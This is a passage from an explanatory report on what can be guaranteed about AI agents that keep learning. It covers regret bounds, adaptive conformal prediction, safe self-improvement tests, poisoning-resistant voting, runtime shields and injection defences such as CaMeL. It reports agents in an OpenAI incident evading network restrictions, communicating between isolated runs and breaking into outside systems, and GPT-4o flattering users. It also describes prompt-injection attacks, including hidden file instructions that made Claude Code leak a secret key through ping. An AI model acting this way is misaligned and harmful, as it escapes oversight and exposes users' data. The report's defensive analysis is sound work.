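| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
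| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against an agent using 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to win at that level. Each known attack also took relatively little computing to fix, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. But the fixes didn't work well against variations that a human player would find no harder to handle. As with the instructions against false memories, testing defences only against fixed attacks makes them look stronger than they are.

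These programs did not update while the attackers trained against them, and the attackers could query their networks as often as they liked. Thieves have fewer chances to test the payment agent, and it may change as they test it. Tseng and colleagues suggest future research on such defences, which update while an attacker is still learning.

Later results outside Go are mixed. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) had more success training an attacking and a defending language model together. This reduced the success rate of new attacks run directly against the defender from 45.0% to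 7.2% for one method and from 61.6% to 25.3% for another.

### Randomness, diversity and delay

Choosing at random works better than adapting quickly when attackers can see what the agent is doing and respond before it changes. Suppose a bank can thoroughly check either transfers or card payments, but not both. If its agent always checks whichever route thieves used last, observant thieves will alternate and never get caught. If it picks a route at random each time, it catches half of them on average.

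If thieves don't watch what the agent checks, checking at random makes no use of what the agent has learned about them. If 90% of these thieves use transfers, an agent that has learned this and always checks transfers catches 90% of them. When some thieves watch and others don't, learning catches more than random checks as long as fewer than about 44% are watching.

Random choices help only if the opponent can't adjust to their probabilities. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who copies EXP3's calculations and sets the loss from each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. With three actions, EXP3 ends up losing about a third of a point per round, while an agent that always chose the same action would have lost almost nothing per round.

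Diversity among agents helps when each one has different weaknesses. Suppose the bank sends each payment to one of five agents at random, and a new tactic fools only one of them. About 80% of the thefts then end in a hold and a phone call, so the bank also gets verdicts the same day. But staff have to maintain and test five agents, and agents with different designs can still share a weakness. The ring attack worked on several Go programs, including the one with a new type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. They consider training with a varied population of strategies a promising alternative.

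Adapting slowly makes sense when attackers can learn from the agent's reactions or trigger them on purpose. If the agent changes its limits after every payment, thieves can send small test payments and see which ones move a limit. If it updates once a month from all payments together, they learn much less from each test. But a monthly update would have come too late for the week-eight attack in Tan and colleagues' data. The bank could deal with both problems by having staff check more payments as soon as something looks wrong, while the agent's lasting rules change slowly.

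## What can be proved about an agent that keeps learning?

Mathematicians can prove limits on a learning agent's average loss, its long-run error rate, how many of its updates make it worse, and the damage from a limited amount of false data. None of these proofs shows that the agent's next decision will be right. The proofs also depend on assumptions that may not hold when the agent is in use, and some of the limits are too loose to be useful until the agent has made very many decisions.

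### Losing little more than the best strategy

Suppose the bank has ten rules for setting payment limits and doesn't know which will work best. Hedge, a standard learning method, gives every rule a weight. After each payment it multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, so rules that lose more shrink faster. It then picks the next rule at random in proportion to the weights. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, set out the proof that the expected regret against the best single rule, for N rules and T rounds, is at most

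ln N/η + ηT/8

The first term is the loss from finding the best rule, and the second is the loss from overreacting to chance. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives a limit of √((T/2) ln N). For 10 rules and 10,000 payments, η is about 0.043 and the limit is about 107, or 0.011 per payment.

This holds for every sequence of losses, including one designed by an attacker, and no method has a better worst case. The random choice is essential. In an example from De Rooij and colleagues, whichever of two strategies is ahead loses the next round. Over 10,000 rounds, each strategy loses about 5,000, but an agent that always follows the current leader loses about 10,000. Hedge would lose at most about 59 more than the better strategy.

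The proof assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the agent learns after each round what every rule would have lost, and that it knows T in advance. Knowing T matters least, since the agent can restart with a larger T and the limit rises only modestly. The second assumption holds at the bank only while staff call about every held payment. If the agent sees only the loss of the rule it used, the limit is of order √(TN ln N), about 480 here, ignoring constant factors.

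The first assumption limits how useful the guarantee is. If a theft of €800 counts as a loss of 1, a regret of 107 over 10,000 payments is worth about €86,000, or €8.60 per payment. Holding every payment would cost the bank at most €5 each, so the guarantee is no use to it at this stage. Over a million payments, the limit falls to €0.86 per payment. De Rooij and colleagues also quote a bound that is tighter when the best rule seldom loses much. If that rule costs the bank €0.50 per payment, the limit over a million payments is about €0.19 per payment.

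Regret bounds hold for even the worst possible sequence, but they limit only the total excess loss, all of which could fall in one week. The rules the agent is compared with may also be poor. If all ten rules approve every payment below €200, the agent can have zero regret and still lose money to every thief who stays below €200. Ordinary regret can also stay low while the agent's own behaviour attracts thieves, as in the earlier example of the test payment.

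### Regret bounds for language-model agents

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied a regret bound to a coding agent that ran on Qwen3.5-27B. At every turn, the method chose one of eight settings for activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it works. The agent learned whether it had succeeded only at the end of a task, so the method used predictions from those internal signals until then and corrected those predictions afterwards. On 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 65% with this method, 62% with the best fixed setting tested and 55% without steering.

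The three-point gap is only 15 problems, and the theorem does little to explain it. Even if predictions were perfect and every task ran for the maximum of 256 turns, the constants in the proof mean that regret could still reach about 84,000 out of a possible 128,000. At 100 turns per task, the proof's limit on regret is higher than the total reward available. The proof also assumes that the reward for each setting at each turn is fixed in advance, but a coding agent's position at turn 20 depends on what it did in the first 19.

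*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for agents that keep their weights fixed and write reusable procedures from feedback. It compares the agent with other complete ways of running it, each facing the consequences of its own actions, as in policy regret. The agent's average excess loss goes to zero if the losses from several sources grow more slowly than the number of tasks. These sources include useful procedures the agent hasn't yet written and differences between the mathematical model and the actual software.

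Some natural designs fail this condition. For example, if the agent may keep a procedure for at most 50 tasks and the proof allows a loss of 1 for the world's response to each switch, the average allowance can't shrink below 0.02 per task, however long the agent runs. Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. But Lean can't check whether a deployed agent meets the conditions, and the researchers showed only that a mathematical example does.

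### Keeping the error rate on target

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction, wide enough to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time. The ordinary version assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable, which drift makes false. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption with a simple update:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

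Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error rate currently used to set the range, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank predicts a range for each payment and holds any payment outside it. The target α and the starting αₜ are both 0.1, or 10%, and γ is 0.01. The first range covers 90% of past payments. If the payment falls outside, αₜ drops to 0.091 and the next range widens to cover 90.9% of past payments. If it falls inside, αₜ rises to 0.101 and the next range narrows slightly.

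Gibbs and Candès prove that over T rounds the error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

For 10,000 payments this is 0.91/100, or about 0.9 percentage points, so between 909 and 1,091 payments fall outside their ranges. The bound holds because αₜ always stays between −0.01 and 1.01. If αₜ drops below 0, the range becomes unlimited, so the next answer can't be wrong and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next answer must be wrong and αₜ falls. Each surplus error lowers αₜ by 0.01 and each missing error raises it by 0.01, so the surplus or shortfall can't exceed 91.

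Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the volatility of 12 stocks with a step of 0.005 and measuring the error rate over two-year windows. The error rate stayed about as close to 10% as would be expected from chance alone, whereas with a fixed level it was far from 10% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

But a method can have the correct long-run error rate and still behave very badly. After 900 payments in a row inside the range, αₜ reaches 1 and the range shrinks to almost nothing. If the customer's habits then change, the method could be wrong up to 112 times in a row. An answer can also be correct because it is vague. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that a method that always answers "anything is possible" is never wrong. A method could hit the 10% error target exactly by giving an unlimited range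 nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

The guarantee limits how many payments the bank holds, but it doesn't ensure that the thefts are among them. An attacker can even exploit it by making twelve odd payments in a row, which pushes αₜ from 0.1 to −0.008. The thirteenth payment then goes through whatever its size, and the error rate still ends up on target.

### Later versions, and tests on language models

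Gibbs and Candès later developed DtACI, which combines several step sizes. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds DtACI's error over shorter periods, even when the size of the shifts is unknown. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method meant to bring the error rate back to target soon after a change. Neither method guarantees that the next answer will be correct, and no method can do so on arbitrary data unless its answers are trivially broad.

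Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a tighter long-run guarantee can make individual answers worse. If a predictor had exactly a 10% chance of error on every payment, luck alone would typically shift its number of errors over a million payments by about 300. The method with a fixed step must keep the surplus within 91, so it has to widen or narrow its ranges to cancel out luck, even when nothing about the payments has changed. Gui and colleagues show that a method can keep the long-run rate within order 1/√T of the target on any sequence and still predict as well as the ordinary method when the data are stable. A much tighter guarantee makes predictions on stable data worse. Their solution uses ordinary predictions and overrides them only when the error count is about to break the limit.

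According to *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), a long-run guarantee may also permit an error before there are resources to correct it. To stay within the error limit at every moment, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities must give broader answers.

Tests on language models have mostly used small ones that answer questions or continue text, which is much simpler than working as an agent. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) gave more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one. They tested this on question-answering with Qwen2.5-1.5B and on toxic text from GPT-2. All the online methods reached the target error rate, but this doesn't show that the weights are good, because the long-run guarantee is the same for any choice of weights. Weighting by similarity was not consistently better than using an ordinary window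 of recent cases.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that ordinary calibration could fail even when the tasks stayed the same. In eight small models, changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or storing the weights less precisely was enough to cause this. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may change much more. The adaptive method can cope with such changes in principle, but it needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. If disputes take six weeks to settle, the method has to adjust during that time without feedback on the disputed answers.

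### Accepting only updates that help

A different approach lets the agent propose any change and puts the guarantee on accepting it. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, aim for this condition:

P(new policy does at least as well as the old one) ≥ 1 − α

The condition refers to a future episode, so past averages are not enough. Suppose a new rule for the payment agent would have saved €0.30 per payment in January, €0.20 in February and €0.10 in March. The average saving is €0.20, so a test that ignores drift would accept the rule. But if the trend continues, the rule will save nothing in April and lose €0.10 per payment in May.

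Chandak and colleagues' method, SPIN, splits past data into two parts. It uses one to find a promising new policy and the other to forecast how that policy and the old one will perform. It switches to the new policy only if the lower end of its forecast is above the upper end of the old policy's. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, that the agent's own actions don't cause the change, and that every action had some chance of occurring in the past data. The guarantee becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

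In a simulated recommendation system, SPIN chose a worse policy 4.7% to 6.6% of the time, depending on how fast users' interests changed, against a target of 5%. A similar method that ignored drift did so 11.9% to 19.8% of the time, and its worst result came with the slowest drift. Faster drift made the data so noisy that this method usually kept the old policy, while slow drift left it confident enough to switch, and it more often chose a worse policy. SPIN also stayed near its target in a simulation of diabetes treatment. It would not help against thieves who switch tactics overnight, because that change is sudden and often a response to the agent's own decisions.

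Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, applied the idea to language-model agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse by more than a chosen tolerance. It tests each update with a kind of betting, which in the simplest case starts with evidence of 1. Each time the new version succeeds on a task where the old one fails, the method multiplies the evidence by, for example, 1.2. Each time the reverse happens, it multiplies the evidence by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With 41 wins and 20 losses for the new version, the evidence would just reach 20.

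The evidence required to accept an update changes from round to round. With a 10% error limit and the error budget split equally over 20 rounds, the first update needs an evidence value of at least 200. If the method accepts it, the second needs only 100, because one mistake would then be half of the accepted updates rather than all of them. A language model can allocate more of the error budget to updates that look promising. If it allocates the budget poorly, the agent misses improvements, but the limit still holds.

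Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a simple rule that accepts every higher-scoring update, using two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the simple rule were harmful, compared with 2.78% for TRUST, which also had the highest final scores. This is the strongest evidence so far that such a guarantee can be practical for a language-model agent. But TRUST's proof assumes that there is no drift, meaning that the mix of tasks never changes, and that reusing test tasks inflates scores by no more than a set amount. SPIN allows for drift but has worked only in small simulations.

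A test can also miss rare harm. If an update drops the fraud-register lookup, which matters for one payment in 20,000, a test on 500 payments has only about a 2.5% chance of including such a case.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) sets a stricter limit, on the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. One way to keep that chance below 5% is to allow 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second and so on. The tenth update would then have to reach about 20,000 in the betting test, so the agent would almost stop learning. The paper's demonstration covered only two attempted updates to an image classifier.

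If the agent can change how it learns, guarantees that hold for any distribution of data also require a fixed limit on how flexible its models can become, according to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). Without that limit, the agent could keep making its models flexible enough to fit whatever it has seen, and its past accuracy would be little evidence of how well it would handle new cases.

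### Learning from feedback that is partly false

Some guarantees hold even when an attacker falsifies part of the data the agent learns from. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied a learner that sees only the reward of the option it chose. To calculate the total corruption C, they take the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round and add these changes up over all rounds. If the payment agent records whether a phone call, text message or app request worked, C is at most the number of rounds in which the attacker falsified an outcome.

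Standard methods can fail even when C is small, because they permanently drop an option after a few bad results, and an attacker can fake those results at the start. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learner at different speeds. A copy that handles one round in 50 receives, on average, only one in 50 of the falsified outcomes, so it learns slowly but falsified outcomes affect it little. Once it has enough evidence that an option is poor, it also removes that option from the faster copies.

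With K options, the expected regret is of order

Σ (KC + ln T)/Δ × ln(KT)

where the sum runs over all options except the best, and Δ is how much worse each one is. The learner doesn't need to know C. For three options, a gap of 0.2 and 50 falsified outcomes, the formula gives about 24,000 over a million payments, or 0.024 per payment, leaving out the constant. Over 10,000 payments it gives about 16,000, which is meaningless because always choosing a worse option would lose only 2,000.

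Doubling the corruption roughly doubles the limit. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any method that does very well on honest data can't avoid losses that grow at this rate. Later work, including *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), improved on their method. If R is the limit for honest data and C is the amount of corruption, *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) proves a limit that exceeds R by only order √(CR) when there is a single best option. With R = 100 and C = 50, √(CR) is about 71. This is consistent with the result from Lykouris and colleagues because it concerns an average over many runs, in which good runs can offset bad ones, while theirs concerns what may happen in a single run.

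In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the attacker must decide what to falsify before seeing the learner's choice in that round, whereas the attacker in Jun and colleagues' experiments could see each choice first. The rewards that aren't falsified also come from fixed distributions, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack while those distributions are changing. These theorems are about simple algorithms and don't extend to a language model that decides for itself which notes to rely on.

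### Outvoting false data

A vote among separately trained models can protect individual decisions against changes to the training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a fixed calculation on each item to assign it to one of k parts of the training data. They train one model on each part and take the most common answer. Adding or removing one item changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

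Suppose the bank trains 100 models on separate sets of past verdicts, and 70 vote to approve a payment while 30 vote to hold it. Adding or deleting a verdict affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the lead of 40 by at most two. The approval therefore survives any 20 additions or deletions if ties count as approvals, and any 19 if ties count as holds. Altering a verdict counts as both a deletion and an addition, because the altered verdict may land in a different set, so the approval is sure to survive only about 10 alterations.

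Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee applies to a single decision and doesn't depend on probability. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. But it only protects the vote from being changed, and the vote may have been wrong to begin with. Each model also learns from just 1% of the data, which is a serious problem for the payment agent because many customers make fewer than 100 payments a year.

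Levine and Feizi tested small image classifiers. For at least half the test images, the classifier's answer was certain to stay the same even if more than 500 training images were added or removed for handwritten digits, 20 for traffic signs, and nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of everyday objects. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) used overlapping parts of the training data and raised the share of protected images by up to 3.05, 4.77 and 3.87 percentage points on these three tasks.

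In principle, a language-model agent could use voting without retraining. The bank could keep five separate stores of notes, send each new piece of evidence to only one of them, and run the same frozen model once with each store. If the model's answers involve no randomness, no two false entries can change the outcome of a unanimous vote. But this works only while the stores stay separate. If a false entry changes one decision, that decision may affect which payments customers make next, and notes about those payments could end up in all five stores. The theorem applies only to a fixed set of data, so it does not cover an agent whose decisions help create the data it receives later.

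### When testing stops

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test which ends cannot bound later harm from an opponent who keeps access to the system, because the opponent can wait to attack until the system has passed. If monitoring continues and can permanently withdraw the system's permission to act, the harm above an accepted rate grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of trials.

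| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Remaining gap | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy | Bounded losses; feedback on the strategies | The best strategy may be bad, and losses may come all at once | A coding agent, though the bound was too loose to matter |
| Long-run error rate close to target | The agent learns whether each answer was right | Errors may bunch, and answers may be too vague to use | Stock data and small language models |
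| Few harmful updates | Smooth drift (SPIN) or a fixed mix of tasks (TRUST) | Rare harms escape the test, and sudden changes break the assumptions | Simulations (SPIN) and language-model agents (TRUST) |
| Loss limited by the amount of false feedback | Limited corruption; honest rewards don't drift | The limit is very loose over short periods | Theory of simple algorithms |
| Decision unchanged by a limited number of false items | Separate training data; no randomness in training | The original decision may be wrong, and an agent's own actions can mix the data | Small image classifiers |

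## What can be guaranteed without trusting what the agent has learned?

Some limits hold regardless of what an agent has learned, if something outside the agent enforces them. A separate check examines each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. If the agent can't alter or bypass the check, the rule always holds, even if an attacker has shaped what the agent has learned. This works best for harms that people can define exactly, such as a crash or a loss of money, and it usually makes the agent less useful.

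### Always keeping a way out

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands as it runs and overriding the dangerous ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains it with the case of a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system reacts to the aircraft's path, whatever the reason for it, so the same method could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

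The system is an example of the Simplex design, which combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple one that people trust, and a rule for switching between them. Suppose a learning controller drives a car towards a wall. The car is d metres away and moves at v metres per second, and braking reduces its speed by b metres per second every second. It can still stop in time if

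v² ≤ 2bd

At 20 metres per second with b = 5, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 39 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is already inevitable.

Every tenth of a second, the switching rule calculates where the controller's next command would put the car. When the car is 42.5 metres from the wall, keeping the same speed would leave 40.5 metres, which is enough room to stop, so the rule allows it. Accelerating to 20.5 metres per second would also leave about 40.5 metres, but the car would then need 42 to stop, so the rule brakes instead. The car starts with enough room to stop, and every step leaves it enough room to stop, so it never hits the wall, regardless of what the controller has learned.

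Sudden full braking is unpleasant and wears out the machine. A barrier condition intervenes more gradually. If h is the safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin h may shrink each second by at most a fraction α of its current value, so it never reaches zero. With α = 0.25 and a controller that sets the speed directly, the car may drive at most 10 metres per second when the margin is 40 metres, and at most 2.5 metres per second when it is 10 metres. A filter picks the allowed command closest to the controller's command. If braking power is limited, h must also account for the stopping distance.

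Shields do the same job in reinforcement learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software calculates in advance the risk of every action in every situation, then removes the risky actions from the agent's options at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works. But small permitted risks add up. If every step may carry a 0.1% risk, the risk over 1,000 steps can reach 63%. One remedy is to set a total risk budget and have the shield track how much remains, as in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025).

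*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies Simplex to a controller that keeps learning in use. When the machine gets close to the edge of its safe region, a trusted controller takes over and steers it back. The learner then trains on the trusted controller's actions in place of its own unsafe ones. The researchers tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with more friction than the learner had trained for. In the runs shown, the protected learner stayed within its safe region even after only two practice episodes, while an unprotected learner did not. A real four-legged robot also stayed within its limits from its first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes, the researchers switched off the trusted controller and the robot still walked safely.

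### What the guarantee depends on

| Requirement | Car and wall | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| A valid model | The brakes are as strong as the formula assumes | The rule counts every route by which money can leave |
| Trustworthy sensing | Correct distance and speed | Amounts from the bank's ledger, not from the agent's notes |
| A safe fallback | A stationary car | A held payment |
| Enough time | Braking starts before the last safe moment | The check comes before the money leaves |

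If rain halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40, so it can crash while following a rule that is safe on a dry road. Cao and colleagues' proof also assumes a limit on how wrong the trusted controller's model can be. The fallback may not be entirely safe either. Holding a payment is usually safe, but not when the payment is the deposit for an urgent operation.

A weak fallback also restricts the learner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) explains that the advanced controller may only enter states from which the trusted fallback can certainly recover. The paper enlarges this set of states by choosing among several trusted controllers.

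When nobody has a good model, a shield can learn one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model that allows for uncertainty about how likely each action is to lead to danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one version of the shield treats nearly every action as safe until its first update, after 1,000 episodes. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a model to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that a sequence is safe. With learned shields, people again have to trust something that was learned, and an attacker may be able to mislead the shield.

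People may switch off a check that intervenes too often. The requirements for the F-16 system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Bank staff might do the same with a check that keeps stopping legitimate payments.

### Treating the model as untrusted

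The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The model can request actions, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each request against a policy and allows or refuses it.

The main argument for using a reference monitor is that attackers have repeatedly got past defences that rely on a model behaving well. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't solve this, since attackers can mislead it too and nobody can state exactly what it will allow. A reference monitor blocks a forbidden action whether it comes from an attack, a mistake or a wrong goal. This is useful for agents that learn, because it is often hard to tell from an agent's behaviour why it has changed.

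However, the monitor must see every action. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. Instructions hidden in a file could make Claude Code read a secret key and send it to the attacker's server by putting it in the address to ping.

Permissions can also limit what an agent can request. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. It can read sensor data and run simulations, but it can send a vehicle only reversible commands with capped values. If a check fails, it leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person.

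The payment agent could likewise be allowed to read customer records but not change them, and to write notes but not edit its basic instructions or the policy. The payment system could also reject any payment that lacks a fresh result from the fraud register. The agent could still learn that the lookup seems useless, as in the earlier example, but it couldn't make a payment without it.

Human approval makes sense for irreversible actions, such as sending a large sum abroad. But people sometimes approve requests they don't understand, especially when requests are frequent. The approval screen should show the payee and amount from the bank's records, because the agent's description could be wrong.

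### Rules on where untrusted data may flow

An agent that reads an invoice may follow an instruction hidden in it. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, guards against this with two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads outside text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call. If staff ask the agent to pay an invoice, the program might use the second model to extract the amount and then pay the supplier's account on file. A hidden instruction could falsify the amount, but it couldn't add a payment to someone else.

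*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all such attacks on the benchmark AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much higher cost when they switched on CaMeL's policies for 16 banking tasks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are the results with the model MiMo-v2.5:

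| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, no exceptions allowed | 54.2% | 432 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The policies interfere with ordinary work because it often depends on untrusted data. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without relying on the bill's contents. Randori's program can make exceptions for particular values, but it must declare them before the agent sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, two of 432 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding exceptions blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from doing the task when the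 file is genuine.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. After a failure, CaMeL retries in an outer loop that the tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so 20 attempts could reveal an account balance of up to a million euros.

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that one CaMeL agent can pass a hidden instruction to another, which treats the whole message as a trusted request. They fix this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the new channel.

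On another benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, separate protection reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new channel reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against those two models only 1.5% and 0% of the time, so CaMeL added little protection for them in this test. It might add more against attackers who adapt to these models.

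A learning agent is likely to have the same problem with its own notes, which are in effect messages to its later self. If it copies a false claim from an invoice into a note, and the planning model later receives that note as trusted input, CaMeL no longer protects the agent. To prevent this, the note would have to keep the invoice's untrusted label. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a language model mixes everything in its context, so for now the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a few months, nearly every note might be untrusted, and the agent could hardly use what it had learned to plan its work.

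### A cap on the bank's losses

Suppose the payment system lets the agent release at most €2,000 an hour without review and sends everything above that to staff. If the bank finds any fault within three hours and then stops the agent, the most it can lose on those payments is

€2,000 per hour × 3 hours = €6,000

This is true whatever the agent has learned, even if thieves control it completely. By comparison, the regret bound for the ten payment rules allowed an excess loss of about €86,000 over 10,000 payments.

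The cap should apply to any 60 minutes in a row. If the allowance instead resets every hour on the hour, a fault that lasts from 9:59 to 12:59 can use four allowances and cost €8,000. A separate allowance for each customer would multiply the possible loss by the number of customers. The bank also can't rely on disputes to find faults, because if disputes take six weeks, the possible loss is about €2 million.

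Instead, staff could pick one in five of the released payments at random and call the customers about them. If each theft is €100, it takes 60 thefts to lose €6,000, and the chance that staff call about none of them is roughly one in 650,000. If each theft is €2,000, it takes only three, and the chance is 51%. The bank therefore also needs a low limit on each unreviewed payment. The cap is certain to hold, but staff will only probably find the fault in time, and the calls don't help if the thief answers the customer's phone.

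At €100 per payment, the cap allows only 20 payments an hour, far too few for a large bank. The bank could apply the cap only to payments that its old, fixed rules would have held. Ordinary payments would go through as before, and the agent could let through at most €6,000 in thefts beyond those the old rules already miss. But the cap doesn't limit needless holds, and thieves could cause more of them by using up the cap with payments between their own accounts.

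### Harms that rules miss

Many harms are hard to express as rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where what counts as sensitive depends on the context. A language model can turn such an instruction into a formal policy, but nobody has a reliable way to check the result. In other cases, a permitted action is harmful because of its content. No permission system would have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users after an update, because the model was only answering them.

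Permitted steps can also add up to a harmful result. If payments above €10,000 need approval, an agent can send €12,000 as four payments of €3,000. The hourly cap would catch this because it counts earlier payments. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies have no natural way to express many rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that something eventually happen.

Even a rule that covers several steps requires someone to foresee the dangerous combination. A thief might have a bank's agent change a customer's phone number on Monday, add a payee on Tuesday and send the money on Wednesday. A bank that foresaw this could forbid payments to new payees for a week after a change of phone number.

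A capable agent may also break through the enforcement. In an incident during internal training and testing at OpenAI, agents used a shared software installation service to get around network restrictions and communicate between runs that should have been separate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all without direction from an outside attacker.

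*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the fault was in how OpenAI built the barriers. The shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, so the network restrictions didn't cover every route. This is a fair defence of the principle, but the incident shows that even a leading AI company can overlook a route. A bank is more likely to cover every route if its agent can reach only a payment system that accepts a few fixed commands, because there are fewer routes to check.

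### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees to much more of what AI does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. In the car example, the model is the braking formula, the specification is that the car must not hit the wall, and the proof takes a few lines.

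Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. For the most serious threats, such as a new pathogen, nobody can model the biology or measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

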